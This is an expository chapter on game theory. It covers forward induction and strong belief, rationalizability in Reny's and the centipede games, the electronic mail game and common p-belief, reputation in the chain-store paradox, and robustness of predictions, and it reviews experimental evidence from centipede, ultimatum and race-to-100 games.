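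This reasoning, called *forward induction*, treats an unexpected move as deliberate and infers from it what the player will do next. It rules out the mixed equilibrium and the one in which Ann declines because both would go to the cinema. This leaves Bob worse off, since he would have got 2 if Ann had declined. His plan to go to the cinema keeps her out much as the threat of a price war does in the entry game. Unlike a price war, though, the plan is a best response if he expects her to go there too, so subgame perfection allows it.

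Neither of the other two rules removes that equilibrium. If Bob believes in rationality only at the start, he may decide after her acceptance that she is irrational. If he believes only in future rationality, he may decide that she accepted by mistake and will now go to the cinema.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, give a precise version of the idea. A player *strongly believes* an event E if he or she is certain of it at the start and at every later point that is consistent with it. If Bᵢₕ(E) is the event that player *i* would be certain of E after the history *h*, then

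SBᵢ(E) = the intersection of Bᵢₕ(E) over all histories *h* that are consistent with E.

A player can be certain of two things at the start of a game and yet be unable to strongly believe both, which helps to show where the disagreement lies. Suppose Bob starts out certain that Ann is rational and that she expects him to go to the cinema. Each belief is consistent with her accepting, but together they imply that she declines. If she accepts, he has to give up at least one of them. Forward induction requires him to keep believing that she is rational and change his mind about what she expects.

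But if everyone in town always goes to the cinema, and Bob can't imagine that Ann expects anything else, he might reasonably find it easier to believe that she has blundered. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, studied how such restrictions on beliefs change the conclusions. They found that context can allow outcomes that forward induction would otherwise exclude, because a player who rules out certain beliefs may be unable to explain a move as rational.

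The signal also depends on memory. *Conditional Recall* (2025) analyses a similar game in which a firm enters a market, and then it and the incumbent each choose between a niche and the main segment. Entering suggests that the firm expects the incumbent to take the niche. This inference can fail if a player can take a pill that erases the memory of the entry.

A related argument applies to players with hidden types. In the earlier example of an incumbent that is either tough or weak, there is an equilibrium in which both types set a high price and the entrant enters whatever the price. Suppose that a low price costs the weak type 1.5 instead of 0.5. The weak type then has no reason to set a low price, because it would get only 0.5 even if the entrant stayed out, compared with 1 in equilibrium. The entrant should therefore take a low price as a sign of toughness and stay out. The tough type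 would then get 2 from a low price instead of 1.5 from a high one, so the equilibrium breaks down.

This test is the *intuitive criterion* of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, which Battigalli and Siniscalchi derive from strong belief in rationality and in the equilibrium path. The test has no effect at the original cost of ½, because the weak type could then also gain from a low price. It depends on what each type wants, whereas some other restrictions on beliefs depend only on the shape of the game tree. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) points out that forward induction can therefore make plausible beliefs that those restrictions exclude.

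### Explaining moves as rational for as long as possible

Bob may also ask how sophisticated Ann's reasoning was. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) introduced *extensive-form rationalizability*, which can be described as a series of assumptions about the other players. The weakest is that they are rational. The next adds that they strongly believe in the rationality of their own opponents, and each further assumption adds another level of strong belief. At every point in the game, a player holds the strongest assumption consistent with what has happened.

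In the centipede, the rule works as follows:

1. A rational Bob stops at move 4.
2. If Ann strongly believes that he is rational, she doesn't pass twice.
3. If Bob strongly believes all this about Ann, he expects her to stop at move 3 if she passes at move 1. He therefore stops at move 2.
4. If Ann expects this, she stops at move 1.

If Ann passes anyway, Bob gives up only the last step. He concludes that she is rational and considers him rational, but has underestimated how well he understands her. He believes she hopes he will pass so that she can stop at move 3, so he stops first. Under Ben-Porath's weaker assumptions, Bob could decide that she chooses by tossing coins, but this rule excludes that belief because a more rational explanation is available.

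Battigalli (1997, *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*) proved that extensive-form rationalizability always gives the backward induction outcome in games with perfect information and no relevant ties. The proof relied on advanced results about stable equilibria, and Battigalli did not know of a more intuitive one. Guarino (2023) found that a version of forward induction still selects this outcome in generic games when we specify only how the players rank the endings, not how strongly they prefer one to another.

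The strategies can differ, however. Battigalli and Siniscalchi discuss a game by Philip Reny that has the same moves as the centipede game but different payoffs.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Both pass throughout | 4 | 0 |

By backward induction, both players stop at every move. Bob would stop at move 4 to get 3, so Ann would stop at move 3 to get 2, and Bob would therefore stop at move 2 to get 2 instead of 1.

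But suppose Ann passes at move 1, giving up a payoff of 3. If she planned to stop at move 3, she could get at most 2, so that plan is irrational. Her pass is rational only if she is aiming for 4, which requires her to pass again at move 3 and Bob to pass at move 4. She must think he is likely to make the mistake of passing there. Bob should therefore expect her to pass at move 3, so he passes at move 2 and then stops at move 4, which gives him 3.

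Ann still stops at move 1, because if she passed and Bob followed this plan, she would get only 2 by stopping at move 3 and 0 by passing again. The outcome is therefore the same as in backward induction, but Bob's plan for move 2 is the opposite. This difference would be visible only if Ann passed at move 1, so someone who observes only rational players would never see it.

The rule effectively ranks strategies by how rational they are, an idea that *Strategic Rationality Orderings* (1996) develops. Here, stopping at once is Ann's most rational strategy, passing twice comes next, and passing once is the least rational. After a pass, Bob assumes that Ann is using the most rational of her remaining strategies.

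The players have to agree on this ranking. To compute it, we must delete every strictly dominated strategy in each round, whether it is dominated at an earlier or a later decision. Suppose we begin Reny's game by deleting only Bob's plan to pass twice, and postpone deleting Ann's plan to pass once. Her plan to pass twice is now dominated at move 3, where it gives her 0 instead of 2. Once we delete it, Bob expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. The order of deletion has changed his strategy, though not the outcome. Backward dominance avoids this problem.

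Battigalli also objects that a player could pretend to be irrational. Ann might pass in the ordinary centipede because she wants Bob to take her for a coin-tosser. Extensive-form rationalizability rules this out by assumption, since it is common belief at the start that Bob will look for the most rational explanation. But an analyst may want to understand exactly this kind of bluffing. Battigalli and Siniscalchi themselves warn that the rule makes strong assumptions about how people revise beliefs, and they don't claim that it is the right form of forward induction.

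### Which rule fits which situation

The table shows what each rule allows.

| | Rationality at the start | Rationality from now on | Rational explanations for as long as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the centipede can end | Move 1, 2 or 3 | Move 1 | Move 1 |
| Bob's plan for move 2 in Reny's game | Stop or pass | Stop | Pass |
| What can happen in the exit game | Ann declines, both go to the theatre, or they miss each other | The same | Both go to the theatre |

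Belief in future rationality fits when surprises are mostly slips, such as a mistyped order on a trading screen, or when a different person will make the later decision. It fits less well when the same player keeps making unexpected moves.

Forward induction makes sense when a player gave something up to make the move and had time to think, and both sides understand the payoffs. A firm that gives up a safe profit to build a factory has probably planned what to do with it. But the inference needs to be fairly reliable. In the exit game, suppose a fraction *s* of acceptances are slips, after which Ann goes to the cinema, and the rest are deliberate. Bob's expected payoff is 1 - *s* from the theatre and 3*s* from the cinema, so he should follow forward induction only if *s* is below one quarter. In Reny's game, stopping at move 2 gives him 2, while passing gives him 3 if Ann passes again and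 1 if she doesn't. He should therefore pass only if he thinks she is more likely than not to pass again.

If the opponents are unfamiliar and nobody knows how they explain unexpected moves, it is safer to assume only that rationality is common belief at the start. The analysis then gives a range of possible outcomes, and the other two rules show how further information could narrow that range.

Recent work has tried to refine or combine these approaches. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) studies a cautious form of extensive-form rationalizability, based on a similarly cautious form of strong belief. Seven proposes a *Historical Equilibrium*, in which players look ahead to the payoffs that are still possible and infer the others' complete plans from past moves. They choose their own plans expecting others to draw such inferences about them.

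## How solutions change when common knowledge is incomplete

Real players rarely have full common knowledge of a game, so it matters whether a solution still holds when they almost have it. To test this, we add a small doubt to the game, solve the larger game that results, and see how the solution changes as the doubt shrinks. In the entry game, if the entrant thinks there is a probability *e* that the incumbent is a type that always fights, its expected payoff from entering is (1 - *e*) - *e* = 1 - 2*e*. It therefore still enters whenever *e* is below one half, but much smaller doubts can change the solutions of other games.

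### The email game

The best-known example is from *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two friends, Ann and Bob, want to eat at whichever branch of a restaurant their favourite chef is working in. The chef is at branch A with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49. Ann and Bob each pick a branch without seeing the other's choice, and anyone who goes to B alone has to pay for expensive parking. Ann's payoff is listed first.

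| | Chef at A | Chef at B |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to A, Bob to B | 0, -4 | 0, -4 |
| Ann goes to B, Bob to A | -4, 0 | -4, 0 |
| Both go to B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only Ann learns where the chef is. If the chef is at B, her computer automatically emails Bob's. Each computer replies to every message it receives, but each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Ann and Bob then see how many messages their own computers sent. With ε = 0.01, an exchange lasts 100 messages on average.

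Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge. After the first, Bob knows that the chef is at B. After the second, Ann knows that he knows, and so on. It seems that after a few dozen messages they could safely meet at B.

But they never do, as long as Ann goes to A when the chef is there. (This is a mild assumption, since A is then never worse for her than B.) When the chef is at B, going there is worthwhile only if the other person goes there with probability *p* such that 2*p* - 4(1 - *p*) ≥ 0, or *p* ≥ ⅔. The argument starts with the shortest exchanges:

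- Suppose Bob receives nothing. Either the chef is at A or Ann's first message went missing. The chef is at A with probability 0.51/(0.51 + 0.49ε), which is about 99% if ε = 0.01. Ann is then at A, so Bob goes to A.
- Suppose Ann sends one message and gets no reply. Either her message went missing, which has probability ε, or it arrived and Bob's reply went missing, which has probability (1 - ε)ε. The probability that hers went missing is therefore ε/(ε + (1 - ε)ε) = 1/(2 - ε), which is more than one half. In that case Bob goes to A, so the chance of meeting him at B is below one half, and Ann goes to A.
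- Suppose Bob receives one message, replies, and hears nothing more. By the same calculation, his reply probably went missing. In that case Ann goes to A, so he does too.

The same argument applies to every longer exchange. Whoever is waiting for a reply thinks their own last message is more likely to have been lost than the reply, and we have already shown that the other person goes to A if that message was lost. Ann and Bob therefore always go to A and expect 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 each, the same as if they had no email. If the chef's location were common knowledge, they could get 2 each.

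Ann and Bob would do better with less communication. Suppose Ann's computer sends a single message and Bob's never replies. If Ann goes to B whenever the chef is there, and Bob goes to B whenever he gets the message, she meets him with probability 0.99. Her expected payoff from B is then 0.99 × 2 - 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, so the plan is an equilibrium. Ann now has fewer levels of knowledge, but she never has to interpret a missing reply.

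Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that people would behave as the result predicts after, say, 17 messages. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically and can extend to more than two players. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed in 2001 that if sending or reading messages lowers players' payoffs, they stop sending or reading the long chains that produce the result. Harvey Lederman attributed the result to the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. Without that assumption, the friends can meet at B after a few messages if one thinks it likely enough that the other will go there regardless of expected payoffs.

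### Common p-belief

The email game suggests that many levels of knowledge are a poor approximation to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed an approximation that keeps all the levels but replaces knowledge with *p-belief*, which means giving an event a probability of at least *p*. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on.

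As with common knowledge, one can check for common *p*-belief without going through infinitely many levels. An event is *p-evident* if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p* whenever it occurs. An event E is common *p*-belief in a given state if some *p*-evident event F occurs in that state and everyone gives E a probability of at least *p* whenever F occurs.

In the version with one message, let F be the event that the message arrives. When it does, Bob is certain of F and Ann gives it probability 0.99. F is therefore 0.99-evident, and it is common 0.99-belief that the chef is at B.

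With automatic replies, the location is never common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more. Suppose some *p*-evident event F made it common *p*-belief. In the shortest exchange in F, the person waiting for the message that went missing thinks an even shorter exchange is more likely. No shorter exchange is in F, so this person gives F a probability below one half, which is too low for F to be *p*-evident. This holds even if the shortest exchange in F has a thousand messages.

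Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, distinguished common *p*-belief from *iterated p-belief*, in which Ann *p*-believes E, Ann *p*-believes that Bob *p*-believes E, and so on along each chain separately. The two are equivalent for knowledge, because someone who knows each of two claims also knows that both are true, but they are not equivalent for beliefs. If each of two claims has probability ⅔, the probability that both are true may be only ⅓. Morris constructed cases in which an event is almost always iterated *p*-belief for a *p* close to 1, but never common *r*-belief for a given *r* above one half.

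*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) sets out a sense in which common *p*-belief restores continuity. In a *strict* equilibrium, every player would lose by deviating alone. Given such an equilibrium of the original game and any δ > 0, if the original payoffs are common *p*-belief with probability close enough to 1, and *p* is also close enough to 1, the game with doubts has an equilibrium in which the players follow the original one with probability at least 1 - δ.

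In the proof, everyone plays their part of the original equilibrium whenever the payoffs are common *p*-belief. Each player then believes with probability at least *p* that the others will do the same. Because the equilibrium is strict, playing one's part is a best response if *p* is high enough. In the email game, meeting at B requires *p* ≥ ⅔. The single message makes the payoffs common *p*-belief at that level, but the exchange with replies does not.

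One can also relax the definition of equilibrium. Suppose replies are automatic and ε = 0.01, Ann goes to B whenever the chef is there, and Bob goes to B if he gets at least one message. The only time either could gain by deviating is when Ann gets no reply, which happens with probability about 0.01. She would then gain about 1 by switching to A. Her expected gain beforehand is only about 0.01, so players who plan in advance might ignore it. But Ann would be much less likely to ignore the gain once she was waiting for a reply.

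### The chain-store paradox

Strictness is a serious restriction in dynamic games, because changing a plan off the path of play usually leaves a player's payoff unchanged. Players also learn from each other's moves, so a small doubt at the start can grow during the game.

In 1978, Selten described the problem that led game theorists to study such doubts. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a different firm decides whether to enter the market, and everyone sees what happened in earlier towns. Each town is a copy of the entry game, with the store as the incumbent.

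In the last town, the store has no later entrant to scare off, so it shares the market. As in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier stage, so all 20 firms enter and the store gets 20 in total. But if fighting the first entrant scared off the other 19, the store would get -1 + 19 × 2 = 37. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the store would always fight and nobody enters, but it isn't subgame perfect. Selten found the induction logically correct but still expected well-informed players to disobey it. He thought explaining this would take a theory of limited rationality.

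*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) offered another explanation, which keeps the players rational but drops common knowledge of the payoffs. Suppose the entrants think there is a small chance that the store is a tough type that always fights. Then there is no equilibrium in which an ordinary store is certain to share in town 1. If there were, a price war in that town would convince every later firm that the store was tough and keep them all out, so an ordinary store could fight once and get 37 instead of 20. This holds however small the chance is, provided there are at least four towns, because a price war lowers the store's payoff by 2 and each firm it deters raises the payoff by only 1.

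An ordinary store therefore has to fight early entrants at least some of the time, so that later entrants still think it might be tough. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that a price war can be rational even if it loses money in the town where it happens.

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players defect throughout in every equilibrium. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that doubts about a player's options, motives or behaviour can explain cooperation in this game. For example, if Ann thinks Bob might be someone who always plays tit for tat, Bob has a reason to imitate such a player until the end is near, even if he isn't one. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

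### A centipede game with a player who may always pass

The centipede game is simple enough to solve completely. Suppose that with probability *e* Bob is a type that always passes, and otherwise he is an ordinary player who maximises his payoff. Bob knows his type, Ann doesn't, and all of this is common knowledge. We look for a sequential equilibrium by working backwards from the last moves.

An ordinary Bob stops at move 4, because he gets 6 by stopping and 5 by passing. At move 3, Ann assigns probability μ to Bob being the passing type. She gets 4 by stopping and expects 6μ + 3(1 - μ) = 3 + 3μ from passing, so she is indifferent at μ = ⅓.

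Suppose *e* is below ⅓. An ordinary Bob can't always pass at move 2, because Ann would then learn nothing from his pass and would stop at move 3, so he would do better to stop first. He can't always stop either, because Ann would then take a pass as proof that he was the passing type and would pass at move 3. An ordinary Bob could then gain by passing at move 2 and collecting 6 at move 4. He must therefore randomise, and so must Ann.

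Let *b* be the probability that an ordinary Bob passes at move 2. Ann randomises at move 3 only if she is indifferent there, so Bayes' rule gives

*e* / (*e* + (1 - *e*)*b*) = ⅓, or *b* = 2*e*/(1 - *e*).

An ordinary Bob must be indifferent at move 2 too, which, as before, requires Ann to pass at move 3 with probability ⅓.

The total probability that Bob passes at move 2 is *e* + (1 - *e*)*b* = 3*e*, because the ordinary type's imitation triples it. If Ann passes at move 1, she gets 1 if Bob stops, and otherwise reaches move 3, which is worth 4 to her. She therefore expects

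(1 - 3*e*) × 1 + 3*e* × 4 = 1 + 9*e*.

Stopping gives her 2, so she passes if *e* is above 1/9. The table shows where the game ends for three values of *e*.

| | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 13% | 60% |
| Both pass throughout | 0 | 7% | 40% |

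A chance of 1 in 9 is more than a tiny doubt, but the threshold falls quickly as the game gets longer. In a centipede game with 2*n* moves and the same pattern of payoffs, Ann gets 2*k* by stopping at her *k*th move. If she passes, she gets 2*k* - 1 if Bob then stops, but if he passes too, she can get 2*k* + 2 by stopping at her next move.

Suppose that at her next move Ann is indifferent when she gives the passing type probability *t*, and that her present belief μ is below *t*. The ordinary Bob randomises so that a pass raises her belief to exactly *t*. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a pass must be μ/*t*, so the ordinary type passes with probability

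μ(1 - *t*) / (*t*(1 - μ)).

Ann then expects 2*k* - 1 + 3μ/*t* from passing, which equals 2*k* when μ = *t*/3. Each extra pair of moves therefore divides the threshold by 3. The threshold is ⅓ at her last move, so it is (⅓)ⁿ at her first.

With 20 moves, Ann passes at move 1 if the chance that Bob always passes is above 1 in 59,049. With 100 moves, the threshold is about 1 in 7 × 10²³. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that Bob always passes in the 100-move game, nobody stops before move 92. After that, the ordinary Bob starts to randomise, and each time he passes, Ann becomes more confident that he always passes.

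For a game of fixed length, the solution converges to stopping at move 1 as *e* goes to zero. But in long games, stopping at move 1 describes play only if doubts are far smaller than anyone could measure. It is common *p*-belief at the start, with *p* = 1 - *e*, that Bob is ordinary, but this does not guarantee stopping at move 1 because Bob's passes weaken the belief. Balkenborg and Winter add that equilibria of such nearby games can satisfy even the strongest refinements, so a stricter equilibrium concept doesn't restore the move-1 solution.

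This explanation is weak because its result depends on which type the analyst picks. If the analyst instead assumed that Bob might be a type who always stops, Ann would have no reason to pass. Rosenthal, who introduced the centipede game in 1981, proposed an approach that needs no special types. Players assign subjective probabilities to every later choice, then use backward induction as if they faced a one-person decision. This approach is more flexible, but it does not specify where the probabilities come from. In the model with types, the analyst has to supply only one number, *e*.

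### Choosing an equilibrium by changing distant beliefs

In the email game, doubts lead the players to the safe choice. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) showed that a different kind of doubt could have led them to the risky one.

In one example, two players each decide whether to attack. Each gets θ if both attack. A player who attacks alone gets θ - 1, and a player who doesn't attack gets 0. If it is common knowledge that θ = 0.4, both attacking and neither attacking are equilibria. A player should attack if the other attacks with probability at least 0.6.

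Now suppose θ is either 0.4 or some other number, with equal probability. One player observes θ, and if it is 0.4, the players' computers exchange messages as before, and each message is lost with probability ½. A player who is waiting for a reply assigns probability ⅔ to the shorter exchange, in which their own last message was lost rather than the reply to it.

- If the other number is -0.4, attacking never pays when θ has that value. By the email argument, nobody attacks after any number of messages.
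- If the other number is 1.2, attacking always pays when θ has that value. The player who receives no message therefore attacks, so a player who has sent one message expects an attack with probability of at least ⅔, which is above 0.6, and attacks too. Everyone attacks after any number of messages.

After a thousand messages, a player in either version has about a thousand levels of knowledge that θ = 0.4. An observer who could check only the first 900 levels couldn't tell which version the player was in, even though the player has only one rationalizable action in each and the two actions are opposite.

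Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this holds generally. For any player in a finite model, any action that is rationalizable for that player, and any number *k*, there is another player whose first *k* levels of belief are almost the same and for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. The action remains uniquely rationalizable after further small changes to the beliefs.

The proof assumes *richness*, meaning that each action is strictly dominant under some possible payoffs. Suppose that attacking is Ann's only best response to some belief about what Bob will do. We replace each possible Bob in that belief with one who is certain that the payoffs make his action dominant. Ann's own beliefs about the payoffs stay the same, but she now has to expect exactly those actions from Bob, so she attacks. Each time we repeat this construction, the change moves up one level of beliefs.

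The only predictions that are robust in this sense are therefore those that hold for every rationalizable strategy, and an equilibrium refinement can't add to them. If a refinement selects one of several rationalizable actions, a different action is the only rationalizable one in some nearly identical situation, so the refinement must select that action there.

Richness is harder to satisfy in dynamic games. No payoffs make Fight strictly better than Share when the entrant stays out, because both plans lead to the same ending. Weinstein and Yildiz deal with this by adding small mistakes, so that play reaches every node with some probability. Chen (2012) extended the theory to dynamic games in *A structure theorem for rationalizability in the normal form of dynamic games*. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz covered infinite-horizon games that are continuous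 at infinity. They found that in repeated games, for any payoffs the folk theorem allows, some slight change in beliefs makes them the only rationalizable payoffs. Refinements therefore can't robustly narrow the set of outcomes the folk theorem allows.

How worrying this is depends on what counts as a small change. In both versions of the attack game, the prior probability that θ is 0.4 is only one half. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris required the prior probabilities to be close too, and under their test some nearby model selects staying home but none selects attacking. Common *p*-belief is also a stricter standard of closeness, and neither version has common *p*-belief that θ = 0.4 for any *p* of one half or more.

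Weinstein and Yildiz defend their standard for situations where players have beliefs but there was no earlier stage at which everyone agreed on the probabilities. In these situations, an analyst can check only a few levels of the players' beliefs about one another's beliefs. Penta (2013) objects that the richness assumption removes all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often more than a reasonable test requires. In an auction, for example, everyone may be sure that no bidder would rather pay more for the same object. The theorem is best read as a warning against using a refinement alone to choose between equilibria when the analyst has no evidence about what the players believe.

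### When one player decides what the other learns

Doubts about a player's rationality can be large, and that player may have a reason to preserve them. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) study a game in which two players alternate moves. Ann knows nothing reliable about Bob's rationality, so she picks the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. Bob knows this, and before play starts he may reveal some of his own future moves. Whatever he reveals is true and binding.

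In one of their examples, Ann goes left or right, and Bob then picks one of two endings. Going left gives Ann 0 or 2, and going right gives her 1 or 3. If Bob discloses nothing, she goes right because that guarantees her at least 1, and Bob then picks the ending that gives her 3 and him 2. But Bob would get 3 from the ending on the left that gives Ann 2. If he truthfully tells her that he has committed to that ending, going left guarantees her 2, so she goes left. The disclosure raises her guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers her actual payoff from 3 to 2.

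Bob can bring about an outcome by revealing the moves he will make along the path to it, provided that at each of Ann's moves, staying on the path then guarantees her more than leaving it. If each player has *n* moves with two options each, this takes at most *n* disclosures, even though the tree has 2²ⁿ endings. Many outcomes fail this test. In an example with 16 endings that give Ann 0 to 15 from left to right, Bob can bring about only those that give her 10, 11, 14 or 15. Finding the best path for Bob may be hard, because the number of candidate paths grows exponentially with the length of the game.

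By the same reasoning, the second mover does better to say nothing in the entry game but to commit in advance in the centipede. In the entry game, a cautious entrant stays out because going in could give it -1. The incumbent gets 2 by saying nothing and would get only 1 if it revealed that it would share. In the centipede, a cautious Ann stops at move 1, which gives Bob 1. If he commits to passing at both of his moves, she can be sure of 6 by passing throughout, and he gets 5. He can't commit with an ordinary promise, because at move 4 he would rather stop and take 6.

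## How people play these games in experiments

People who play the centipede game for money rarely end it on the first move. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had students play a version in which the first mover can take 40 cents, leaving the other player 10 cents, or pass. Each pass doubles both amounts and gives the other player a chance to take the larger amount. If nobody takes the money in four moves, the first mover gets $6.40 and the second gets $1.60. By backward induction, the first mover should take the 40 cents.

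Only 7% of the four-move games ended at move 1. Another 36% ended at move 2, 37% at move 3 and 15% at move 4. In the other 5%, both players passed at every move. According to the teaching site EconPort, first movers stopped immediately in 1% of games in a six-move version and in 15% of four-move games with higher stakes.

The 138 students came from Caltech and Pasadena City College and never met the same opponent twice. According to Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), only one took the money at every opportunity, and nine never took it. One student left with $75, whereas taking 40 cents every time would have earned about $7, including the show-up fee. Games late in a session tended to end sooner, and a replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found somewhat faster movement towards the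 equilibrium.

These percentages don't explain why people pass. Players may care about more than their own money, may not have worked through the game, or may expect the opponent to pass. Some experimental designs can separate these explanations.

| Design | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Look at choices at the last move | There is nothing left to calculate or predict, so a player who gives up money probably cares about something else |
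| Use a game with a winning strategy and one fixed prize | Neither generosity nor beliefs should matter, so errors point to a failure of calculation |
| Change the opponent | A player who can do the calculation but acts differently has probably changed expectations |
| Record which payoffs players look at | A player who never looks at later payoffs can't be using backward induction |
| Ask players what they expect | We can check whether their choices are best responses to their beliefs |

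### Two conflicting results with chess players

If anyone uses backward induction, it should be people who spend their lives looking ahead in games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of chess players stopped at move 1 when they played against each other, including all 26 Grandmasters who moved first. In a laboratory experiment, students reached the backward induction outcome about ten times as often against chess players as against other students. Facing a chess player doesn't make a student better at calculating, so the students had probably changed their expectations. (They may also have felt less generous towards chess players.)

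Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, got a very different result with 206 players recruited at two American chess tournaments. Their experiment closely followed the earlier field design. The first mover could take $4 and leave $1, and the amounts doubled with each pass, reaching $256 and $64 if the players passed at all six moves.

| Move | Amount the player could take | Pairs who reached the move | Share who stopped there |
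|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | 102 | 4% |
| 2 | $8 | 98 | 10% |
| 3 | $16 | 88 | 19% |
| 4 | $32 | 71 | 35% |
| 5 | $64 | 46 | 59% |
| 6 | $128 | 19 | 63% |

None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped at move 1. Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating at tournaments, where they sometimes agree to a draw or to split the prize money. One Grandmaster said he passed because his opponent was a friend he could trust. But this doesn't explain why the chess players in the earlier study stopped. The pairs in the later study also played other games together, but those who played the centipede game first passed just as readily, so this doesn't seem to be the reason either. The conflict between the two studies remains unexplained, so neither result is a safe guide to how experts play in general.

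Passing was also profitable. First movers who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken. At move 5, taking the money gave $64, while passing gave $32 if the opponent then took it and $256 if the opponent passed. Seven of the 19 opponents passed, so even at that point passing was worth about $115 on average. A selfish player who knew how this group behaved would have passed at every move except the last.

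A selfish player who calculates perfectly and has correct beliefs might therefore still pass early in the game. In that case, common knowledge of rationality fails, because the player knows that some opponents won't maximise their own money.

### When money is not the whole payoff

The seven players who passed at move 6 each gave up $64. They didn't have to look ahead or guess what their opponent would do, so they either made a mistake or cared about something besides their own money. For example, they may have wanted to reward an opponent who had passed three times.

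The *ultimatum game* gives similar evidence. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 1982. In many later experiments, responders have rejected roughly half of the offers of less than a fifth of the money. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 prefers getting nothing to accepting an unfair split. The rejection can't come from a failure to look ahead, because the responder moves last.

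The proposer's behaviour is harder to interpret. An offer of $4 or $5 could come from a concern for fairness, but it could also come from a selfish player who expects the responder to reject a smaller offer. Such a player is using backward induction correctly, as Amy does in the earlier example when she offers Beth half.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained their centipede results by supposing that a few players are altruists who always pass. Selfish players then have a reason to imitate them for a while, just as an ordinary Bob imitates the type who always passes. A model with about 5% altruists and some random errors was enough to match the data.

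Altruism can't explain the passes in a later experiment. As Engineering & Science describes it, the two amounts began equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller amount to the larger one. The total never grew, so an altruist had no more reason to pass than a selfish player. More than half of the games still went beyond move 1, though they ended soon after.

Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, varied the ending of a six-move centipede game. If both players always passed, they got nothing in one version and an equal split in the other. About 160 people played each version online, and each person played two games. Under backward induction, the first player stops at move 1 in both versions.

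When passing at every move gave the players nothing, most games ended early, with peaks at moves 2 and 3. When it gave them an equal split, some games still ended early, but many continued to the end. The equal split raised the probability that both players passed at every move by 24 percentage points. Players in this version also learned to cooperate more, since the share of games that ended at move 1 fell from 30% in the first game to 15% in the second.

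Before playing the centipede game, participants made six choices about dividing money with a stranger. Those who gave more weight to the stranger's money tended to pass more, but the difference was modest. The average game ended at move 2.9 if neither player was prosocial by this measure, and at move 3.4 if both were. Scores on a test of careful reasoning, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, didn't predict how long the games lasted.

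To explain the results, Saponara and colleagues fitted a model in which players value each unit of the other person's money at some fraction of their own. The best estimate of that fraction was 0.1 in the version that ended with nothing and 0.4 in the version with an equal split. But both versions drew participants from the same online pool, so a stable concern for others should have given similar numbers. The equal split probably also changed what people expected, by giving both players an obvious goal.

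### Whether people can do the calculation

Levitt and colleagues tested calculation separately by having the same chess players play *race to 100*. Two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. If the first player adds 3, for example, the second adds 7. This works against any opponent, so beliefs about the other player's rationality don't matter. A player who has worked out the strategy would play differently only if they wanted the opponent to have the prize.

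In 57% of pairs, a player brought the total to 10 and made no mistakes from then on. In another version, players could add any number from 1 to 10. The winning totals are then 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, so the first player should start with 1. Only 13% of pairs solved this version at the first step. The reasoning is the same in both games, so many players had probably noticed a pattern in the round numbers instead of working backwards from 100.

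Skill at the race did not predict stopping in the centipede. Fifteen people made no mistakes in either version of the race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede, and all ten passed. Two of the fifteen reached move 6, where both passed even though passing lowered their own payoff. The people who did worst in the race passed about as often as these fifteen. The group with perfect scores is small, but its behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that people pass because they can't work backwards.

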